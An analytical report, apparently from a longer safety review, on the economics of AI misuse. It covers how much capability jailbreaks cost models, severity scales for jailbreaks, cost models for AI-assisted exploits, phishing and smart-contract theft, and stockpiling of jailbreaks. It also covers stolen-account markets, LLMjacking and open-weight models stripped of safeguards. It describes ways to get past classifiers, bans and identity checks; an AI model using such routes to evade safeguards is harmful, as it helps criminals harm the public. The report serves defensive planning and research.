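The open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B normally got about 94% of the school mathematics questions right. An attack in which a second model rewrites the request cut its accuracy to about 8%, a tax of 91%. Other attacks had almost no tax, including one that fills the prompt with examples of the model complying. Neither an attack's success rate nor the model's size predicted the tax, which was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter Llama as for the 8-billion one.

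A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found the opposite trend in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of science questions, mostly biology. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

Much of the difference comes from decoding. In 19 of the 28 jailbreaks, a cipher disguises the request, and the weaker models often failed to decode it. Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

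The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of one generation of models, while Zhu and colleagues compared models that differed much more in ability. The highest taxes in the 2025 study also came from attacks that rewrite the request, which may distort the question, whereas the 2026 jailbreaks insert the request into a fixed template. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The 2026 study is the better guide to current models, although it covers only one company's models.

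The jailbreak tax remains for some kinds of work. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. Long projects probably resemble that test more than they resemble a multiple-choice exam.

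The strongest attack, AISI's automated Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting by only 2%. When Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, it got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past them, depending on the model. Making the attack better at evading the classifier did not make the answers worse. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the current classifiers, and the complex ciphers that succeeded reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Loss of accuracy is therefore still a real obstacle for attackers who can't run an automated search.

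Even small taxes matter in a long project with no checks. If accuracy on these questions translated directly into success per step, which is doubtful, a 2% loss would cut the chance of completing 50 steps from about 8% to about 3%, and a loss of a third would make success practically impossible. But the 2% loss would barely affect an attacker who can repeat failed steps. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on a meaningful loss of capability, and that developers test each combination of model, jailbreak and task before they assume one. This is sensible because the attackers who would suffer least from the tax are also the most able to get past the safeguards.

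### Rating one successful jailbreak

Developers also need a way to decide how urgent a particular jailbreak is. After the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the industry had no consistent way to do this and began work on a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic then published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

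The rating adds up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Output that an expert must sort through to find the parts that work scores lower.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
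- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

A score of 0 for capability gain ends the assessment at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

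By this standard, the Fable 5 jailbreak behind the export controls was minor, since even the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. A jailbreak's rating therefore depends partly on how badly other companies protect their models, but comparing it with the alternatives is still the right way to estimate added harm.

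Breadth matters most for projects with many steps, since a broad technique is more likely to work for all of them. It is a poor measure of danger when one success is enough to cause the harm. A jailbreak that only reveals one unknown, critical flaw in software used by millions of people would score 0 for breadth but could still be disastrous. Anthropic allows for this by treating the total score as a minimum, so assessors can raise the rating if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, but they can't lower it.

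The Frontier Model Forum released its own version for use across companies in November 2026. It scores similar qualities from 0 to 3 and uses capability gain to set the minimum and maximum for the other scores, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

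Other scales leave out capability gain. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reporting jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10, as its *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains. The share of AI companies affected counts for 25% of the score and the share of models for 15%, while flexibility across subjects and the danger of the output count for 30% each. This helps rank techniques by how many products need a fix. But a jailbreak that got every model to find Log4Shell would score as high today as it would have in December 2021, although the vulnerability is now well known.

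## When misuse pays, and when an attacker waits

In the inequality for a project worth starting, V is the value of success to the attacker. For criminals, V is the money an attack brings in, which depends on how many people it reaches and how much it takes from each. AI can raise both, so a project can become worthwhile even if safeguards don't weaken.

### Victims, profit and fixed cost

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a criminal's profit:

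value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

The last term is largely a fixed cost. An attack on software with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to develop than one on software with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software and on crude methods that work on everyone, such as encrypting victims' files with ransomware and demanding payment.

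The number of victims an attacker needs to break even is the fixed cost divided by the profit per victim. The numbers in the table are invented. A generic attack earns an average of $0.50 per user, because most users yield nothing, while an attack that an AI model tailors to each victim earns $5.

| Fixed cost | Victims needed, generic attack | Victims needed, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
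| $2,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| $200 | 400 | 40 |

A generic attack with a fixed cost of $20,000 makes a profit of $30,000 on a program with 100,000 users. If the fixed cost falls to $200 per program, an attacker can make the same profit from 100 obscure programs with 1,000 users each, none of which was worth attacking before.

Carlini and colleagues measured the fixed cost of finding flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of which had severe flaws. The model calls cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, which the researchers judged too expensive. Companies with millions of users pay an average bounty of $501 for this type of flaw. If its value were proportional to the number of users, the same flaw in one of these extensions would be worth at most about 50 cents. Criminals may value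 flaws differently from companies, but 50 cents is far below $90, and the $270 excludes the researchers' time.

The researchers also tested whether AI could get more out of each victim. Searching half a million old company emails for passwords cost $1.50 with a conventional tool and $60 to $100 with a language model, which found about twice as many passwords with fewer false alarms. The extra cost pays off if a password is worth more than $0.40. Mistakes matter little in this kind of crime, because if 10% of attacks fail, the attacker loses about 10% of the revenue.

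These results date from May 2025, when Carlini and colleagues thought language models were still worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The models have improved a great deal since, so the method of calculation holds up better than the conclusion that such attacks don't pay.

### Cost per message and cost per victim

Phishing tricks people into giving away passwords or money, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used five AI models to write 17,916 spear phishing emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email. That is probably too low for GPT-4, the most expensive model, because the text lengths and prices in the paper imply about $0.012, though that is still very little per message.

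The study's success rates, from 60% for the open-weight Gemma 7B to 94.3% for GPT-4, measure how often a model produced a usable email, not how often anyone fell for it. For ethical reasons, the researchers sent no emails. They had 70 people rate emails for suspicion on a five-point scale. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75, compared with 4.44 for real phishing emails. The raters were not the people the emails targeted, so the ratings show that the emails look plausible but not how many targets would fall for them.

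*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that in a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on links in fully automated spear phishing emails, about the same as for messages by human experts and compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. To steal money, an attacker also needs the email to get past spam filters and the reader to enter a password, and then has to turn that password into money.

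Suppose 20% of emails reach an inbox, 54% of the people who receive them click, 10% of those who click enter a password, and the attacker can make money from 5% of the passwords. Only the click rate comes from research; the other rates are invented. About one email in 1,850 then leads to a theft. At 1.2 cents per email, the writing costs about $22 per victim. If the attacker also spends five hours on each theft, at $15 an hour, that adds $75, so the writing is the smaller part of the cost.

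The savings are much larger compared with writing each email by hand. At half an hour per email, the writing time would cost about $13,900 per victim, so the attack would be profitable only against rich targets. Attackers could always send generic phishing emails cheaply, but with a 12% click rate they would need about 8,300 emails per theft. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues think that getting emails delivered is now the main obstacle, and personalisation helps most there, because each email that gets past the filters is more likely to earn money.

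### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency automatically. Researchers can attack a copy of the blockchain and count how much a thief would have taken. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in October 2025, in a project with Anthropic. They chose 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws and at least $1,000 available to trade, and ran two AI agents on each.

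Each agent found two new flaws and took $3,694 by exploiting them in simulation. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the whole scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109. The total profit of $218 would not pay for 15 hours of work at $15 an hour. One flaw accounted for about $2,500 of the revenue, so an agent that missed it would have lost more than $2,000.

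A profit this small is sensitive to the fixed cost. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by about 70%. If the cost of the scan fell by the same share, to about $1,040, the profit would rise twelvefold, to about $2,660. The scan's cost may fall by less, because most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing.

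Later tests show much larger sums. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, gave Anthropic's models 12 contracts that thieves had robbed after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next model, and was the only one to break all 12. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, simulated revenue has doubled about every 0.7 months. These sums can't be compared with the $218, because the models didn't have to search for vulnerable contracts and had eight tries at each one.

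Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, went further and told the agents which function was vulnerable and what type of flaw it had. The best agent took $57.4 million across 200 past thefts, at a cost of $2.39 per case. Xiao and colleagues paid $1,738 per flaw. The difference suggests that finding the target accounts for nearly all the cost of such a theft, although the models and tasks differ.

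*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) is the main counter-evidence. Five agents had six hours each on 22 real incidents, and none produced a profitable attack in 110 tries, although the best had succeeded on 61.1% of a curated set of flaws. The agents often gave up after repeated failures or couldn't chain the necessary steps. Huang and colleagues' best agent, tested later, recovered 44% of the original thief's profit on average. Newer models and the extra hints probably both contributed to the difference.

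### More thefts, but smaller ones

If AI has lowered the fixed cost, criminals should now be attacking more targets and poorer ones. Cryptocurrency crime in 2026 fits this prediction. Projects lost about $972 million in 207 hacks in the first half of the year, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). The number of hacks was the highest on record, but losses were less than half those of a year earlier. The security firm CertiK (2026), which counts incidents differently, found that a growing share of attacks through code flaws hit contracts more than a year old. There were 73 such attacks in six months, compared with 45 in all of 2025, according to an article carried by LCX.

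Thieves may be using AI to search old code that nobody had thought worth reading, but investigators can rarely prove it. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* reports that they infer it from an attack's sophistication and from the sudden rise in thefts. Better security could also explain why losses from decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts) have fallen since 2022. Immunefi, the security firm behind The Block's figures, credits continuous security coverage and bug bounties for the fall.

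### Attackers who don't want money

Carlini and colleagues model only attackers who want money, leaving out those motivated by ideology, disruption or espionage. A document that a spy wants may have no market price. Terrorist groups seek publicity, legitimacy, intimidation, recruitment and polarisation, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Multiplying profit per victim by the number of victims makes little sense for spies or terrorists.

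Money and time still limit these attackers, even though they don't weigh costs against revenue. An attacker who can't recover the money must already have it, and how long they persist depends on how much time they are willing to spend, as in Clymer and colleagues' curve. Extra costs that would make a theft unprofitable for a criminal would hardly affect a state. The risk of being caught also matters less to an intelligence officer whose government protects them, or to someone who expects to die in the attack.

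Budgets are therefore a better guide than profits. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sorts attackers by skill, budget and intent. Its least capable type is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000 for an operation. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that a first cyber jailbreak would cost $206 on Grok 4.5 and at least $14,200 on the best-defended models. An amateur who already has the tools could afford the first, but the second is far beyond that budget, though a well-funded group could afford it.

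CTC Sentinel's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable tools to sophisticated ones, and that many of the AI threats people expect from them remain hypothetical. If that preference holds, a safeguard that makes answers unreliable may deter them more than one that makes answers expensive. This history is only modestly reassuring, because AI tools are becoming cheap and reliable. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, notes that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat such an event as a credible concern.

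Some states do want money. Bloomberg reports that groups linked to North Korea probably carried out two thefts in April 2026, worth almost $600 million together. The profit model fits these thefts well.

### Using a jailbreak now or saving it

An attacker with a working jailbreak also has to choose when to use it. Using it now makes the provider more likely to notice and block it, and next year's AI model will be able to do more harm. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a small model of this choice.

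A jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works halves every h months. It may stop working because the provider improves its classifiers, because someone else reports it, or because it fails on new models. Meanwhile, the value of misusing the latest model rises by one unit every τ months, starting from one unit today. An attack that would earn $100 now would earn $200 after τ months and $300 after 2τ. The expected value of waiting Δ months is

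U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Waiting pays as long as the value grows faster than the chance of success shrinks. The value grows at a rate of 1/(τ + Δ) per month, which falls over time, and the chance shrinks at a constant rate of ln 2/h. The two are equal when

Δ = h/ln 2 − τ

and if this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, the time in which the length of tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling, according to the research organisation METR. The table shows the results for different half-lives.

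| Half-life (h) | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value (using it now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

With a 12-month half-life, the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by the time the attacker tries it. Waiting still has the higher expected payoff, because a success would be worth four times as much. Below a half-life of about three months, the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

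### Reasons not to wait

A jailbreak's half-life is the most important number in the model, and nobody has measured it. The essay mentions that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years, but a jailbreak has to keep working on AI models that don't exist yet. In FAR.AI's test, none of the universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 stayed universal on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better protected in other domains, so the half-life probably varies a lot by subject.

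The attacker may also prefer money now to money later, which the model doesn't include. Suppose they value a payment half as much if it comes k months later, because they have debts or may be in prison by then. The effective half-life is then 1/(1/h + 1/k) months. With h = 12 and k = 6, it is four months, and the best wait falls from 13 months to about six weeks. With k = 4, the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

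While an attacker waits, rivals can rob the victims as well as reveal the jailbreak. Xiao and colleagues' agents found two flaws. A thief exploited one four days after the agents found it and took about $1,000, and a well-meaning hacker moved the money exposed by the other to safety. A criminal who had saved either flaw for a better model would have got nothing.

Competition from defenders can also make attackers hurry. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a race to find a flaw in a system. The attacker gives up once

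m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ is the rate at which it repairs them, v is the value of access to the attacker, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is what the search costs. If the defender finds few flaws, a somewhat higher rate of discovery makes the attacker search harder, since a slow search would probably lose the race. With repair speed fixed, the attacker's effort peaks when the defender finds flaws at a quarter of the rate needed to deter the attacker, and then falls. The defender gains throughout, because the attacker's chance of winning keeps falling and is already down to 50% at the peak. The model covers flaws in a system rather than jailbreaks, but a provider that hunts for jailbreaks is in a similar race.

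An attacker also has little reason to save a jailbreak that is easy to replace. If a new one costs a few hundred dollars, they can use the first today and find another next year. Stockpiling is therefore plausible mainly for the best-defended models, where finding a jailbreak takes a specialist hours or costs thousands of dollars by random search.

The model may understate the gain from waiting because it assumes that the value of misuse rises by one unit every τ months. If the value doubled every τ months instead, an attacker with a half-life longer than τ would gain by waiting for as long as the doubling lasted. The smart-contract results grew that way, at least in simulation. The essay acknowledges that the true curve could be steeper or flatter than its straight line.

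There is little direct evidence that attackers stockpile jailbreaks. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do, by analogy with software flaws, but it names no case. In the Mexican campaign, the attackers used their jailbreak as soon as they had it. But a saved jailbreak leaves no trace, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that well-funded groups don't stockpile them.

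### What observed attacks leave out

If even a few strong attackers are waiting, counts of observed attacks underestimate what attackers can do. Suppose ten groups each hold a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life and act as the model predicts. The provider would see no attacks from them for 13 months, and then about five working jailbreaks at roughly the same time. A first year without successful attacks would be poor evidence that the safeguard will hold in the second year.

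Observed attacks also come only from people who already find today's models useful. According to the essay, skilled groups may have no interest in jailbreaks yet because the models are too weak for their purposes. Some of them would start looking for jailbreaks once a model was useful enough to justify the effort, and they could be better at finding them than the people providers have dealt with so far.

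Bounties are more exposed to this problem than paid testing, because red-teamers earn money by revealing what they find, while anyone who finds a jailbreak can sell it or keep it. With a 12-month half-life, a jailbreak that would earn a criminal $10,000 today (an invented figure) is worth about $19,000 if saved, which is more than the $15,000 maximum in Anthropic's bounty programme.

The bias is probably small for everyday fraud, where attackers need money soon and can replace a jailbreak cheaply. It is largest for rare, serious attacks on well-defended models, where providers also have the fewest observed attacks to learn from. In those cases, attackers are most likely to use saved jailbreaks when a much more capable model is released. A provider that needs a month to respond, like the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, would still be responding during the weeks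 when those jailbreaks are most valuable.

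## Buying access and switching to weaker models

If a jailbreak costs $15,000 to find, that cost deters only attackers who have to find it themselves. Others buy someone else's account, subscribe to a service whose owner has already bypassed the safeguards, run their requests on a stranger's server, or settle for a weaker model. These routes lower A, the cost of access in the inequality for whether a project is worth starting, and some also bring S, the cost of searching for a jailbreak, close to zero.

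### Accounts at a discount

Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers, has found underground markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, discussed the trade with the Financial Times in September 2026, and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported the details. ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, so the largest discount would cut the top price to $6. Some sellers offer "guaranteed access", meaning they replace the account for free if the provider bans it.

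Most buyers probably pay more than that. In a campaign that researchers uncovered in the winter of 2025–26, sellers charged 40% to 60% less than the retail price, according to Techzine. Google reported on 8 September 2026 that the average price of an AI account had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that the numbers of buyers and sellers on the forums it watches had grown sharply, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. When price and the volume of trade rise together, demand has usually grown faster than supply. Google attributes the rise to the cost of powerful models, which it says has become the biggest obstacle for attackers who want to use them.

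Some sellers of AI access use malware that copies API keys from the settings files of developers' AI tools. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes others who hijack accounts or exploit free trial credits. A third source is bulk registration. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a hacking group linked to China that had tried to use a script to open premium accounts, complete the phone check and cancel the accounts at once. Another group with Chinese links pooled accounts from several providers behind a relay. Pooling makes it harder for a provider to judge each user's requests together, because one account may carry several people's traffic and one person's requests may go through many accounts.

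The cheapest access on record was advertised on a Russian-language cybercrime forum. On 13 March 2026 a newcomer calling himself Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus and told readers where to buy Claude API keys for $4, according to Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*. On 21 June he returned with a product, an automated website scanner that uses Claude Opus 4.8 for the most serious weaknesses. Maor concludes that Trim built the scanner using a $4 key, but the forum posts he describes show only that Trim recommended the reseller. The price is also hard to interpret without knowing how much use a key allows before it stops working.

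### What cheap accounts do to bans

In the earlier ban calculation, an attacker needed about six accounts per success against a moderately defended product and about 200 against one with a better classifier and stricter bans. The calculation used invented success and ban rates, but it shows how much the price of an account matters.

| Price of one account | Six accounts | 200 accounts |
|---|---|---|
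| $200 (top subscription at full price) | $1,200 | $40,000 |
| $6 (97% discount) | $36 | $1,200 |
| $4 (reseller's key) | $24 | $800 |

An amateur with $1,000 could not afford a success against the stronger safeguards at full price. The largest discount would still leave the price just over the budget, but $4 keys would bring it within the budget. The attacker would also spend time on replacements. If each one takes ten minutes, another invented figure, 200 of them take about 33 hours, which is worth roughly $500 at $15 an hour.

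Guaranteed access is unlikely to remove the money cost altogether, because a seller who charged $6 and then supplied 200 free replacements would soon go out of business. The guarantee probably works for customers who rarely get banned, because they already have a reliable jailbreak or their requests look harmless.

A provider can disrupt more misuse by finding the reseller than by banning buyers one at a time, since one pool of accounts may serve many attackers. Google suggests that providers look for the network infrastructure associated with pooling services.

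### Chatbots sold to criminals

People who don't want to jailbreak a model themselves can pay for a chatbot that will help with crime. In June 2025 such services cost about €60 a month, according to Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025). The finding came from the security company Cato Networks, whose researchers traced the chatbots to altered versions of two existing models, xAI's Grok and Mixtral. Later that year, Google found that the market for AI tools made for criminals was growing, according to TechRadar's *Google warns criminals are building and selling illicit AI tools*.

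Sellers don't always admit where their models come from. One service advertises that it is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that ThreatDown researchers analyzed the service's code and tied its main capability to Grok, and that the chatbot's answers also pointed to Grok. If that is right, Grok's provider could cripple the service by fixing the jailbreak or closing the accounts behind it.

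A subscription service spreads the cost of a jailbreak over its customers. A hypothetical service with 100 subscribers paying €60 each would take in €6,000 a month. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking the less protected models costs a few hundred dollars, so this income would pay for a new jailbreak every week. It would not cover one jailbreak of the best-defended models, for which FAR.AI's lower bound was $14,200. Sellers therefore have a reason to build on whichever capable model is cheapest to break. Grok's appearance in both investigations fits this, since Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test, but two services are too few to establish a pattern.

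### Other people's AI servers

An attacker can also use AI that somebody else is paying for, which security researchers call LLMjacking, after "large language model". In its two main forms, the attacker either uses a victim's credentials to send requests to a commercial model or takes over computers and runs a model on them. Victims have faced fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026).

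According to ITmedia's account of Google's September report, an intruder got into an organisation's cloud systems with an access token that a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder set up AI software there, applied for a larger allowance of graphics processors in the victim's name, and ran the software on the victim's data. Attackers can also have motives besides money. Techzine reports that a group linked to China runs open-weight models on hacked infrastructure to avoid the monitoring that comes with a commercial API.

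A decoy that Symantec, a security company, set up to look like an unprotected AI service received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*). Most came from people looking for open servers, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings, so the number measures interest in such servers more than successful hijacking. One operator, however, sent the decoy complete instructions for an automated attack tool that was meant to scan for targets, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, running for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

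Those instructions included a jailbreak. The operator could not know what was behind the open server, and many such servers pass requests on to a commercial model through the owner's paid account. Hijacking therefore spares the attacker the bill, removes the link to their identity, and protects their own account from a ban. It avoids safeguards only if the model behind the server has none.

### The cheapest model that is good enough

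An attacker who can't get help from the best model may be able to use a weaker one. For any task, the cost of misuse is the lowest sum of S and A among the models capable of it. Developers of the other models can't raise that cost by increasing S or A for their own models.

Suppose three models are on the market, with capability scored from 0 to 100. The best hosted model scores 90 and costs $15,000 to misuse, a middling hosted model scores 70 and costs $300, and an open-weight model scores 50 and costs $20. Writing phishing emails requires a score of at least 30, breaking into a badly secured network at least 60, and writing an exploit for well-tested software at least 85. All these numbers are invented. Each of the last three columns in the table changes one thing from this starting position.

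| Task | Starting price | Best model hardened to $150,000 | Middling model hardened to $5,000 | Open-weight model improves to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Break-in, weak network | $300 | $300 | $5,000 | $20 |
| Exploit, well-tested software | $15,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

Making the best model ten times as expensive to misuse raises only the cost of the exploit. A much smaller investment in protecting the mid-tier model makes a break-in almost seventeen times as expensive, but that investment would become worthless if a better open-weight model were released.

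Models rarely divide neatly into those that can do a task and those that can't, because a weaker model may just succeed less often. Suppose the open-weight model could write the exploit in 10% of runs and the best model in 50%, at $5 a run. Each exploit would cost an average of $50 in runs with the weaker model and $10 with the stronger one. The attacker saves $40 per exploit by using the best model but must first pay $15,000 to jailbreak it, so the best model is cheaper overall only after about 375 exploits. Making the best model harder to jailbreak therefore pushes small operations to weaker models first, while large ones still have a reason to jailbreak it.

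Attackers can also use several models in one project. Trim's scanner gave the hardest work to Claude Opus 4.8 and had GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, write the reports. A tool built this way needs a jailbreak only for the steps the weaker model can't do, and it sends fewer requests to the provider that monitors use more closely.

### Evidence that attackers switch

Trim's March guide lists several models to try when Claude refuses a request. As a last resort, it suggests renting a server for $3 an hour to run an open-weight model with its refusals removed. At that rate, 100 hours cost $300, about the price of one jailbreak for a less protected commercial model.

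In June 2026, the security company Sysdig observed someone using an exposed AI server over several days to run an automated hacking tool. The tool requested at least seven different models by name. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four were open-weight, including one whose safeguards someone had removed. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, infers that the operator had pointed a tool written for paid services at a free server. Every target was on a private practice network and Clark says the operator's intention is unclear, so the case is better evidence of how easily software can switch models than of what criminals do.

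Anthropic's record of misuse on its own platform is consistent with this pattern. Apart from one case of distillation, the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos, its most capable and best-defended models. Strong safeguards may have kept attackers out, or attackers may have found the older models good enough. This is weak evidence for either explanation, because Fable 5 was generally available for little more than two months of that period and Mythos was available only to approved organisations.

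Anthropic also can't see what happens after an attacker leaves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that skilled attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. A fall in misuse on one platform could therefore mean that misuse has fallen overall or that it has moved elsewhere, and only data from several providers could show which.

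### Open-weight models with the safeguards removed

The cheapest substitute is an open-weight model that no longer refuses anything. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how easy it is to make one. Reporters used freely available software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, carried by The Irish Times. Altered models answered questions about poisons and toxic gas, wrote code for stealing card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse.

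The software's developer says that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that others have downloaded those models 13 million times. He also says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and downloads overstate the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the same model many times. Even if only one download in a hundred represented a separate person, 130,000 people would have a model without safeguards, and most would not have needed the skill to alter it themselves.

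The test shows that refusals are easy to remove, but not that the altered models are dangerous. Llama 3.3 was an old model by May 2026. One question it answered was about the lethal dose of a poison, which toxicology references also print and which doesn't help anyone make the poison. The newspaper didn't report whether the code or the advice worked. These limits matter little for phishing, fraud and abusive material, which don't need expert accuracy to succeed, but they matter a great deal for weapons.

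Google told the newspaper that removing safeguards is a known problem for all open models, and that it evaluates its own before release. A person close to Meta said the company doesn't release models that it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material out of the training data for its open-weight models. If a developer does none of this, the safeguards on its open-weight models protect mostly against casual misuse. In AISI's testing, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to the published summary of Davies' 2025 talk.

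Anyone can run an open-weight model privately, and some people leave theirs open to strangers. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that the company and another security firm, Censys, scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that were running these models and would answer outside requests. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools, which may include running code or calling other software. An attacker who finds one can use it without paying or having an account. Of these computers, 56% were on the networks of telecom and home internet providers, where there is often no company to shut them down.

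At least 201 of the machines had standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The actual number may be higher, because the researchers could read the instructions for only about a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, according to Newsmax, which carried Reuters' account of the survey.

The total of 175,108 overstates how many machines an attacker could use at any one time. More than a third of the machines appeared only once, while about 23,000 produced most of the observations. The most common models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters or fewer. Such models are useful for spam and simple scams but far less capable than the best systems. The survey measured how many machines were exposed, not how many were misused, though Symantec's decoy suggests that many people are looking for such machines.

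State groups use open-weight models too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining them for intelligence work instead of developing their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

### What still raises the price

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so safeguards on the best models still delay misuse. The Irish Times puts the lag at 6 to 12 months historically. In the three-model example, the exploit would cost $15,000 until an open-weight model reached a score of 85, and then it would cost $20. During the delay, software makers can use the best model to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to disease in nine months.

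The lag between open and closed models also varies by task. In Anthropic's autumn 2026 test, the open-weight GLM-5.3 built working exploits for the Chrome browser almost as often as Claude Mythos did. Safeguards on Mythos would have added little to an attacker's costs for that task, whatever the average lag.

Identity checks make access more expensive, but by how much depends on the check. Google's findings suggest that phone verification is a weak obstacle, since attackers have software that automates it. Checking official documents or approving organisations individually, as Anthropic does for Mythos, would be much harder to automate. Like other account checks, these would fail against stolen credentials. They could also make stolen accounts more valuable, which would raise the price for attackers but reward the thieves who supply them. Vetted access also leaves the provider with fewer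 customers to watch, and the provider knows roughly what each of them should be doing.

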